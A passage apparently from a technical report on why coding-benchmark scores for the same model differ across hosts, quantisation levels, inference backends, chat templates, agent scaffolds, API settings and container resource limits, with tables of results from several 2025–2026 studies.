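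In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, using 2,000 prompts and about half a million output tokens per host. They compared the hosts' scores with scores from the researchers' own copies of the model at different levels of compression.

| Host | Result |
|---|---|
| Groq | Close to the 16-bit model, as advertised |
| SiliconFlow | Close to an 8-bit model, as advertised |
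| Cerebras, DeepInfra | Further from the 16-bit model; both used an older chat template and system prompt |
| Hyperbolic | Further from the 16-bit model; cause unknown |

A chat template is the fixed text and markers that a host puts around a user's message before passing it to the model. Karvonen and colleagues think the older template accounts for much of the deviation at Cerebras and DeepInfra. They warn that a high score shows a different set-up, not necessarily a worse model.

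### Harmless and harmful changes

The template problem affects most of these tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured it by keeping the weights of five models fixed and adding one of three system messages: a single space, one short sentence or a paragraph of customer-service instructions. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five in which the message was a single space. The test was right that the text produced was different, but all 10 results were false alarms as evidence that a host had swapped the model. Such false alarms can easily happen in practice, since 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints showed token counts that didn't fit the model's official template.

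Wang and colleagues propose testing a model's choice of tools instead of its wording. They give it several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks over 50 tries in each of 20 situations. The test gave one false alarm in the 15 cases and still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It suits coding agents, which work mostly through tool calls, but it is designed to ignore small changes in text that could still affect a patch.

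An evaluator can also widen the definition of an honest host, but this reduces the test's statistical power. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* presents another test that compares an endpoint with a local copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when this test and Model Equality Testing were recalibrated to tolerate the temperatures, penalties and default prompts that honest hosts use, neither could detect a host that sent 10% of 200 requests to a cheaper model.

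That much substitution could change the result of a close comparison. If the advertised model solves 60% of a set of short problems and the cheaper one solves 40%, sending a tenth of the problems to the cheaper one lowers the score by two points. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is about that size.

*API-TAIL* offers a more powerful test. It first adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, then counts the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to produce. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged endpoints that served the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. It did worst when the substitute was a close relative of the advertised model, the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. In that case it never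 detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

A real change to the weights may not affect a coding comparison. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of extra training, which is unlikely to change which bugs a model can fix. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their HumanEval accuracy, and the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A large distance sometimes meant only that two bad endpoints failed in different ways. A test of the first token could also miss a host that makes its models write shorter answers at busy times, which might well make an agent do worse on a long task. When a test detects a change, rerunning the benchmark is the only way to find out whether the score has moved.

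### Closed models have no outside reference copy

For closed models, the developer's own API is the closest thing to a trusted copy, so it can serve as the reference for checking versions sold by resellers. Wang and colleagues found no difference between nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter and the same models on OpenAI's service.

Unofficial resellers did much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it, often to users in countries that the developers don't serve. The services' addresses appear in the code of 187 research papers. The study tested 24 endpoints at three popular services, using a program that identifies models from their answers to specially written questions, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about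 37% through each of the three resellers. Such tests can't prove which model was behind an endpoint, and the results may not hold for the other 14 services. They are still a good reason to distrust a coding score for a closed model if the paper doesn't name the service it used.

Outsiders cannot check the developer's own endpoint in this way. They can only compare its current responses with earlier ones that someone saved. If OpenAI or Anthropic had changed a model between the launch-day benchmark and the first outside sample, none of these tests could detect it. Later researchers can test whether a model has changed since a benchmark run if the evaluator saved a few hundred short responses that day and the developer still makes the model available.

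## Why the same open weights score differently on different hosts

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights, but a benchmark score also depends on how the host runs them. The host decides how precisely to store the weights, which software runs them, how to format each request and how long an answer may be. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes an early comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and hosts. In August 2025, the company tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at 11 hosts, running it 32 times at each on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The median score was 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI.

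CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's score was accidentally low because its old version of vLLM, a popular inference backend, ignored the reasoning-effort setting and ran every request at medium instead of high. Microsoft fixed the fault within days, and Azure's median rose to 93.3%.

### Compressed weights

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, which reduces the memory a model needs and the cost of serving it. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every token. The most likely token usually stays the same, but a long answer contains many points where the top tokens are almost equally likely, and one different token can lead to a different program.

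*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120b. Its composite score combines nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and other skills. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with more tests.

| Measure | Lowest endpoint | Highest endpoint | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 73.8 | 78.6 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 41.5% | 51.0% | 9.5 |
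| HumanEval+ (code) | 80.5% | 86.2% | 5.7 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger gap of 12.5 points for mathematics and code, which these scores don't support. Six of the endpoints, often sold under labels such as "Turbo" or "Fast", used 8-bit weights. They averaged 9 points lower on AIME than the 13 endpoints with 16-bit weights, so quantisation seems to explain most of the gap in mathematics.

The coding gap is harder to interpret because the best and worst of 19 scores would differ by about 3.7 standard deviations on average even if all the endpoints were identical. If repeated runs of HumanEval+ on one endpoint had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 5.5 points. The AIME scores are also far below the 93.3% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model, probably because of a lower reasoning effort or a shorter output limit. The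 gaps between hosts could differ at other settings.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compared two models with their 4-bit versions, made with the AWQ method. The table shows how many points each score changed after compression.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.7 | +4.9 |

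On HumanEval, each change is a net difference of five problems out of 164. Even if compression had changed the outcome on only those five problems, a standard paired test would give a p-value of 0.06, so neither result is good evidence of a real effect. Verma concludes that evaluators should test the exact compressed file on the tasks they care about, because a label such as "4-bit" doesn't specify the compression method or how much performance suffers.

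### Chat templates and tool calls

A chat template must match the format used in the model's training. Agents also depend on the host's parser to extract tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes, for example to run a command. A fault in the template or the parser can make a capable model score very poorly.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a case. A contributor ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM and sent it 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on this test, and the vLLM set-up produced 218. The contributor found three faults:

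- vLLM passed on only those options that the template's code explicitly declared. It silently dropped the option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so the model carried on the conversation as plain text instead of giving a structured reply.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's raw code into the prompt.
- The parser expected labels such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser threw away the whole call.

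After repairs, the same test produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts. In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that wasn't included in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can choose, and it corrects badly formed labels in earlier messages. The downloaded weights don't include these safeguards, so a score from Moonshot's API can be higher than the weights alone would achieve.

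Moonshot tests other hosts with the same kind of requests. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures the share of tool calls that fit the required format, and also whether the model calls tools at the right times. For the second measure, it treats the official API's decisions as correct and computes an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host also made. Because the model's choices are partly random, the official API scores only about 84% when compared with itself, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The table shows Moonshot's results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 at 12 outside hosts, tested on 15 November 2025.

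| Hosts | F1 | Calls in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, Novita | At least 80% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | At least 80% | 99.8% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 96.7% |
| AtlasCloud, Baseten, Together, Volc | At least 80% | 72–73% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

When Moonshot ran the model on the public versions of two backends, vLLM and SGLang, 76% and 73% of calls were valid, respectively. The four hosts at 72–73% may therefore have been running public software without additional safeguards. A host that does well with one model may do worse with another. On the same day, DeepInfra's share of valid calls was 100% for this version and 87% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so its results warrant caution, but it has published the test program and half of the requests.

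Invalid tool calls could seriously disrupt long coding tasks, though they usually just waste steps because most scaffolds return an error and let the model try again. If 96.7% of calls are valid and failures are independent, an agent has only a 37% chance of making 30 valid calls in a row. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer verifier, released with Kimi K2.6, that includes SWE-bench tasks. Those tasks could show how much the host affects a model's ability to repair real codebases, but Moonshot has not released that part of the test.

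An evaluator's software can also be incompatible with a model's chat template. Verma scored MMLU's multiple-choice questions both by letting the model write an answer and by reading the probability of each answer letter at the first position after the template. The two scores differed by 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Coding benchmarks avoid this problem because they run the model's code, but they still have to extract the code from the answer, and that step went wrong in the GPT-4 dispute.

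### Output limits, ignored settings and failed requests

A model that runs out of tokens before it finishes gets no credit for its work. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different output limits and changed nothing else. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256 and 93.2% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59% of the answers. Default limits can be very low. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) reports a default of 16 tokens in vLLM, 20 in Hugging Face's Transformers library and no limit in Ollama, a program for running models locally. Evaluators normally set their own limit, but a host may enforce a lower one.

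Epoch AI found this and other faults when it tested five open-weight models at a range of hosts: gpt-oss-120b (at three levels of reasoning effort), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 Thinking and the September 2025 version of Kimi K2. It ran each model four times per host on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and also ran GLM-4.6 on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. Scores differed between hosts for every model.

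| Fault | Where Epoch AI found it |
|---|---|
| Host refuses requests because there are too many | Six hosts, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter |
| Answer is empty or stops early, below the token limit | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter |
| Output limit is lower than advertised | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras |
| Output limit is too low for the test | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras for gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens |
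| Reasoning setting gets lost | Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, where gpt-oss-120b did equally well at all three levels |
| Request takes more than 10 minutes | A few responses |
| Model repeats itself until it reaches the limit | Rare |

Epoch AI dropped hosts from a test if their output limit was too low for it. With only four runs, chance could explain small differences between the remaining hosts. Counting errors as wrong answers suits a test of hosts but exaggerates how much the host affects carefully run benchmarks. If 5% of requests fail, for example, a true score of 60% becomes 57%. Epoch AI normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the runs behind the scores it publishes on its benchmarking site.

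Evaluators may not notice a host's errors. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes hosts that reported success but returned an empty answer or an error message. An evaluation program could easily record such a response as a failure by the model. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which routes requests between hosts and therefore benefits from evidence that hosts differ.

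Hosts serve newly released models least reliably. Epoch AI found that hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Two models are a small sample, but the early problems with gpt-oss-120b on Azure and Kimi K2 on vLLM fit the same pattern. A new model often needs a new template, a new parser and changes to the backend, and hosts find the bugs only once people use it. Benchmark organisations want to test new models immediately, so many influential scores come from the period when hosting is least reliable.

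OpenRouter has tried to reduce the problem by choosing hosts more carefully. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that a hand-picked set of hosts scored 10–20% higher on two tool-use benchmarks than OpenRouter's default choice. Since March 2026, OpenRouter has re-evaluated hosts about every five minutes and, by default, used the results to choose hosts for requests that include tools. This probably improves the average score, but it also means that a coding study may use several hosts in one run unless the researchers fix the host.

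An open-weight model can give different answers to the same input even on a single host. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British party manifestos 100 times each, with eight models at 33 hosts. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual hosts. The labels never changed on the researchers' own hardware at temperature zero.

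### Backends on identical hardware

Two studies compared inference backends on a single machine instead of across hosts. The larger, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026), ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, Ollama, llama.cpp and LMDeploy, with Transformers as the reference. It kept the hardware, 16-bit precision and prompts the same, set the temperature to zero, processed one request at a time and averaged 12 runs. Even so, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 16.6 points lower on GSM8K with Ollama (61.9%) than with Transformers (78.5%).

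The largest gaps came mainly from two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added an extra beginning-of-text token, even when Pape and colleagues told it to leave the prompt unchanged. Removing this token raised the GSM8K score by 7.4 points for the DeepSeek model and 8.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The token had no effect on Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use one. Ollama also penalised tokens that had already appeared. Turning off this penalty raised the DeepSeek and Llama scores by 11.7 and 1.7 points.

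A repetition penalty could be especially harmful for code, which constantly reuses the same names and symbols. Ollama had the lowest score for four of the five models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, but Pape and colleagues traced the causes of the score differences only on mathematics and science questions.

Other differences come from rounding. Backends order their calculations differently to save time, and some reuse stored work from earlier prompts. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, which can change the model's choice between two nearly tied tokens. These effects moved some GPQA scores by up to 3.5 points, but no single optimisation consistently raised or lowered them. Users can correct the defaults, but they can't remove all of the rounding differences without losing the speed that makes these backends useful.

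Readers often can't tell whether the choice of inference backend affected a published score. Pape and colleagues identified 2,257 conference papers that ran open-weight models locally and released no code, and only 36% of them named the backend.

In the second study, Masoudian and colleagues tested three models with about a billion parameters each on five software frameworks and six benchmarks. They first used temperature zero and identical settings, then added random sampling, and finally let each framework use its own defaults. The average variance between frameworks was 0.00074 in the first condition and 0.00190 in the last. From this ratio, they attribute about 39% of the variability that users see with default settings to the framework itself, and the rest to sampling and differences in the defaults.

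The 39% is a share of the score differences between frameworks, not a change in a model's score. It assumes that the causes add up, which Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true. The effects varied widely by model. With matched settings, moving from Transformers to Ollama changed scores by an average of 5.5 points for the Llama model and 1.0 for the Gemma model. Ollama used a separately converted copy of the weights, which may account for part of these changes. The benchmarks covered knowledge and social bias, so the 39% may not hold for coding.

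### Effects on coding scores and rankings

Most of the largest effects were measured on mathematics tasks. The table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest scores in the two studies that also measured code.

| Comparison | Code | Mathematics | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 points | 9.5 points | – |
| Six backends, range across five models | 2.6–5.7 points | 0.1–16.6 points | 3.5–8.6 points |

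The coding results in both rows come from short, self-contained problems. The Kimi tests measure tool calls, which coding agents need, but not whether the agent fixes a bug. None of these studies reports resolve rates for the same model and scaffold on different hosts. Long agent runs allow more errors but also more chances to recover from them, so it is unclear whether the host would affect scores more or less on repository tasks than on short problems.

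A change of a few points often leaves the ranking of models intact. Pape and colleagues found that their models ranked in the same order as on Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of backend and benchmark. The exception was on science questions, where Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 35.9% to 33.3% on Transformers but lost by 35.4% to 35.9% on LMDeploy.

This is reassuring for comparisons between models of very different strength, but it assumes that every model runs on the same backend, and published comparisons often mix set-ups. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B beat the DeepSeek model by about six points when both ran on Transformers, but it would have lost by four if it had run on Ollama instead. On LiveCodeBench, no mix of backends would have changed the order of the five models, although the gap between the closest pair could have shrunk to 1.1 points. For coding, the choice of backend is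 therefore unlikely to reverse a lead of 10 points, but it could easily reverse a lead of two or three.

### The disadvantage for open-weight models

Evaluators usually test a closed model on its developer's own service, where the developer is responsible for the template, the parser and the output limit. They often test an open-weight model on a third-party host, which may have got any of these wrong. Rounding can move a score in either direction, but refused requests, truncated answers and broken tool calls nearly always lower it. Comparing a closed model with an open-weight model on a third-party host is therefore likely to underrate the open one, especially in the weeks after its release. An open-weight model's launch scores can also overstate the results a buyer will get, because the developer controls the set-up for those tests and the cheapest host may perform worse.

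A fairer comparison of the models themselves uses the open-weight developer's API or a carefully checked private installation. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* ran open models on vLLM with the developers' recommended sampling settings, and closed models through fixed API versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) now runs the official weights of several open models itself and reports how much of the accuracy from those runs each host preserves. Its tests include 500 tool-calling tasks, each run three times. Evaluators can use the results to rule out bad hosts before running a coding benchmark.

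These options are not always practical, because running the largest open-weight models requires expensive hardware, and Epoch AI notes that developers' own APIs often give weaker guarantees about data security than other hosts. An evaluator who needs to keep test problems secret may therefore have to use a third-party host, and first check that the model's scores there match the developer's published scores on a public benchmark.

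## Agent software, API settings and computing resources

After fixing the model snapshot and host, an evaluator still has to choose a scaffold, the API settings and the machine on which the agent runs its commands. Each of these can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. Epoch AI reports that the choice of scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 points for GPT-5.

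### What a scaffold contains

A scaffold supplies the system prompt and the tools. It also determines how much of a command's output the model sees, when the agent must stop, and what happens when the conversation outgrows the context window (the most text a model can take in at once). In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested three popular scaffolds that differ in most of these respects.

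| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line only | Also tools for searching and editing files | Also tools for searching and editing files |
| Instructions and tool definitions sent with every step | 800 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 16,600 tokens |
| When the conversation gets too long | The run stops | OpenCode shortens the history | Claude Code shortens the history |

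How a scaffold handles long conversations matters most when the context window is small. Lewis (2026, *Same Model, Different Harness*) gave a model 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a context window of 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks when the scaffold kept the full conversation. It solved 72 when the scaffold shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The effect is probably much smaller with ordinary context windows. In one of Liu and Han's tests, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of 45 hard tasks, but the other two scaffolds also failed most of those 11.

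The way the agent submits its work had a much larger effect. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on 350 coding issues with two submission methods, using the model GLM 5.1 for both. When the model had to write out its patch as text, the resolve rate was 19.3%, and the grading software couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches because of errors such as wrong line numbers. When the model edited the files and the benchmark's software produced the patch, the resolve rate rose to 71.2%.

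Small design choices can also lower scores by several points. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Liu and Han traced this to responses that hit the output limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when this happens, but OpenCode doesn't. As a result, 34 of OpenCode's runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.076).

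### Crossed tests of models and scaffolds

Researchers run several models in several scaffolds to find out whether the scaffold changes the models' rankings as well as their scores. At least seven teams published such tests in 2026. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests three models of similar strength in three scaffolds built for the study, ranging from deliberately basic to elaborate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) uses terminal tasks, and *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) covers long AI research tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, and *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses office and software work.

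| Test | Models × scaffolds | Tasks | Runs of each pair | Largest change in one model's score | Order of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 × 7 | 350 | 3 | 24.3 points | Same in every scaffold |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 × 3 | 445 | 1 or 2 | 9.2 points | Same in every scaffold |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 50 | 1 | 8 points | Same in every scaffold |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 3 × 3 | 36 | 3 | At least 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Same in every scaffold |
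| Shi and colleagues | 9 × 2 | 82 | 1 | 8.5 points | Top five the same, lower places changed |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 100 | 2 | 13 points | Reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 × 7 | 274 | 1 | 39.2 points | Changed |

Rankings mostly stayed the same across scaffolds when the models' scores were far apart. In Zheng and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GLM 5.1 by at least 6.4 points in all seven scaffolds, and GLM 5.1 beat Qwen 3.6-flash by at least 10. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test were never more than 5 points apart within a scaffold. With only 100 tasks, chance could have produced several of the six reversals.

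Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of comparable strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. In their test, the variance in scores between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends heavily on their choice of models that were almost tied and their inclusion of a scaffold that could not recover from errors. Shi and colleagues ran eight models, from small to leading ones, on 54 benchmarks and got the opposite result, with the range of the model effect 5.2 times that of the scaffold effect. The two results are compatible because the scaffold can decide the order of two strong models even if it is a minor factor between a weak model and a strong one.

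Some models are also poorly suited to particular scaffolds. In Yao and colleagues' test, Kimi-K3 came ninth of ten in Claude Code, with a mean score of 60.0, and joint third in OpenCode, with 69.5. Liu and Han similarly found that HY4-Preview solved more of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did in mini-SWE-agent (25 against 20.5 on average), but fewer in OpenCode (22.5 against 27). Weaker models generally seem more sensitive to the choice of scaffold, since models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds in Yao and colleagues' test.

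As a control, Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold. On the 45 hard tasks, these reruns typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as changing the scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%. Many published scaffold effects come from single runs, so part of each may be chance. On the larger task set, eight of the 12 differences between two mature scaffolds were reliably under 5 points.

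All of this assumes that every model runs in the same scaffolds, but leaderboards often mix scaffolds. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GLM 5.1 in its best scaffold (73.1%) beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in its worst (71.5%), although DeepSeek wins in every scaffold they share. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in one standard scaffold, but one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 55.4% in Claude Code. Listing that 55.4% beside the other five models' standard-scaffold scores would show a large lead that comes mostly from the scaffold.

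### A common scaffold or each developer's own

Using the same scaffold for every model removes one difference between them. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, for comparing models, and warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that, on average, 89% of the gain from automatically evolved scaffolds came from overfitting. Some of these scaffolds contained ready-made solutions, and the most extreme no longer called the model at all. A commercial product such as Claude Code has to work for many customers, so its developer is less able to overfit it in this way.

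But a common scaffold can favour some models, because developers may train a model with particular tools and formats. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model that resolved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent and 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it. How much a model depends on its scaffold may vary with the training method. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to imitate example runs from one scaffold produced valid submissions only 17.7% of the time in another. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, produced them 83.9% of the time in the same unfamiliar scaffold.

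Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by including a command line, a file editor in Anthropic's format and a patch tool in OpenAI's format in its scaffold. Other developers often adopt these two formats, but a model trained on a different one could still be at a disadvantage.

Testing each model in its developer's own scaffold shows what the developer's customers can achieve and avoids blaming the model for poor results caused by unfamiliar tools. Shi and colleagues measured how much the choice between developers' own scaffolds and a common one affects the gap between closed and open-weight models. Their common scaffold was Terminus-2, which has only a command line. The table shows the five best models.

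| Model | Type | Developer's scaffold or Claude Code | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 28.0% (Codex) | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 20.7% (Claude Code) | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 13.4% (Gemini CLI) | 11.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 8.5% (Claude Code) | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 6.1% (Claude Code) | 8.5% |

GPT-5.5's lead over GLM 5.2 is 19.5 points in the first column and 9.7 in the second (Terminus-2). Neither figure is clearly right. Terminus-2 lacks the image and web tools that some tasks need, so it may understate the strongest models' performance. The first column is unfair in a different way, because the closed models ran in their own developers' products and the open-weight models in Anthropic's. One task is worth 1.2 points, so the open-weight models' small gains in Terminus-2 amount to one or two tasks, and each pairing of model and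 agent software ran only once.

On ordinary bug fixes, a model may gain little from its developer's own scaffold. In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead, with a plausible range of 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the other three.

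A common scaffold is better for supporting claims about models, provided that it has the tools the tasks require, and developers' own scaffolds are better for claims about products. Using both is more informative than using either alone. If the models rank in the same order in both, readers don't need to decide which kind of scaffold is the fairer test, and if they don't, the ranking depends on the software. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two scaffolds each. The main objection is cost, since using both kinds of scaffold at least doubles the number of runs.

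Public leaderboards often list only the best-scoring agent for each model, as Epoch AI's table for Terminal-Bench 2.0 does. This favours popular models, because a model that many teams have submitted has more chances at a lucky or well-tuned result than one with a single entry.

### Settings that evaluators cannot match

Many studies set the temperature to zero for every model, but some closed models don't let users change it. Evaluators can instead leave every model at its provider's default, as Liu and Han did, though the defaults may differ. Differences in temperature may not matter much for current reasoning models. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain.

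Reasoning effort is harder to standardise because developers have no common scale for it. Two models set to "high" may write very different amounts of reasoning before they act. Some agent products also fix the effort or adjust it during a run, and Epoch AI notes that evaluators can't always correct this or find out what the product did. The effect of reasoning can also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but gained 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. They used 45 tasks, so each gain amounts to only one or two tasks.

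System prompts usually differ too. Zheng and colleagues gave all seven scaffolds the same description of each task but did not change their built-in prompts, tool definitions or stopping rules, because these are part of each scaffold's design.

The format of the request can matter more than any of these. Most hosts accept OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which makes it convenient for testing many models with one program. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points between its own API and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. This is probably because Chat Completions can drop the model's earlier reasoning between steps, so the agent has to work out its plan again. Both figures come from the developers, and the larger one isn't for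 coding.

Using the same API format for every model can put some at a disadvantage. Anthropic supports only some of its features in OpenAI's format, so Claude may score below its ability in a program built around that format. Using each developer's recommended API is usually fairer, but requires writing and checking separate code for each one.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Evaluators can avoid part of the matching problem by comparing configurations given the same amount of money or number of tokens. Each model can then use the settings that suit it within that budget. Vats and Golev recommend this because cost varies far more than success rate. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of their tasks in the scaffold Goose and 50% in OpenCode, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task. Differences in how the two programs count tokens may explain some of that gap.

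Models with similar scores can also differ widely in cost. In Zheng and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resolved 71.5% of the issues for $12 in the GenericAgent scaffold, while GLM 5.1 resolved 71.2% for $338 in OpenClaw.

Comparing models at equal token counts is different from comparing them at equal cost. An agent resends its whole history at every step, and providers charge less for input they have recently processed. The developer of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for this repeated input, and DeepSeek charges 3.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If 95% of an agent's input is repeated, the customer pays about 32% of the full input price for the first model and 8% for the second. Token counts aren't fully comparable either, because models split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

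The choice of scaffold can affect one model's costs more than another's. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. Giving each model the same budget would therefore put GLM-5.3-Flash at a disadvantage in Claude Code that it wouldn't have in OpenCode.

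This makes comparing models at equal cost only a partial remedy. It suits buyers better than scientists, because prices reflect business decisions as well as computation. The price of an open-weight model varies by host, and a model run on the evaluator's own hardware has no price, which is why Liu and Han left their two locally run models out of the cost comparison. A tight budget also favours models that finish quickly. Reporting scores at several budgets would show whether the ranking depends on the amount chosen.

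### Memory and processor limits

Coding agents install packages, compile programs and run tests, so the machine they work on can affect their scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment on this effect. The company had noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computing cluster.

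The cause was the way the cluster enforced memory and processor limits. Terminal-Bench recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. A container has separate settings for the resources it is guaranteed and the limit at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard used a service that allows such spikes.

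Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. The published results for three of the six show the pattern.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher or less, within noise (p = 0.40) |
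| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

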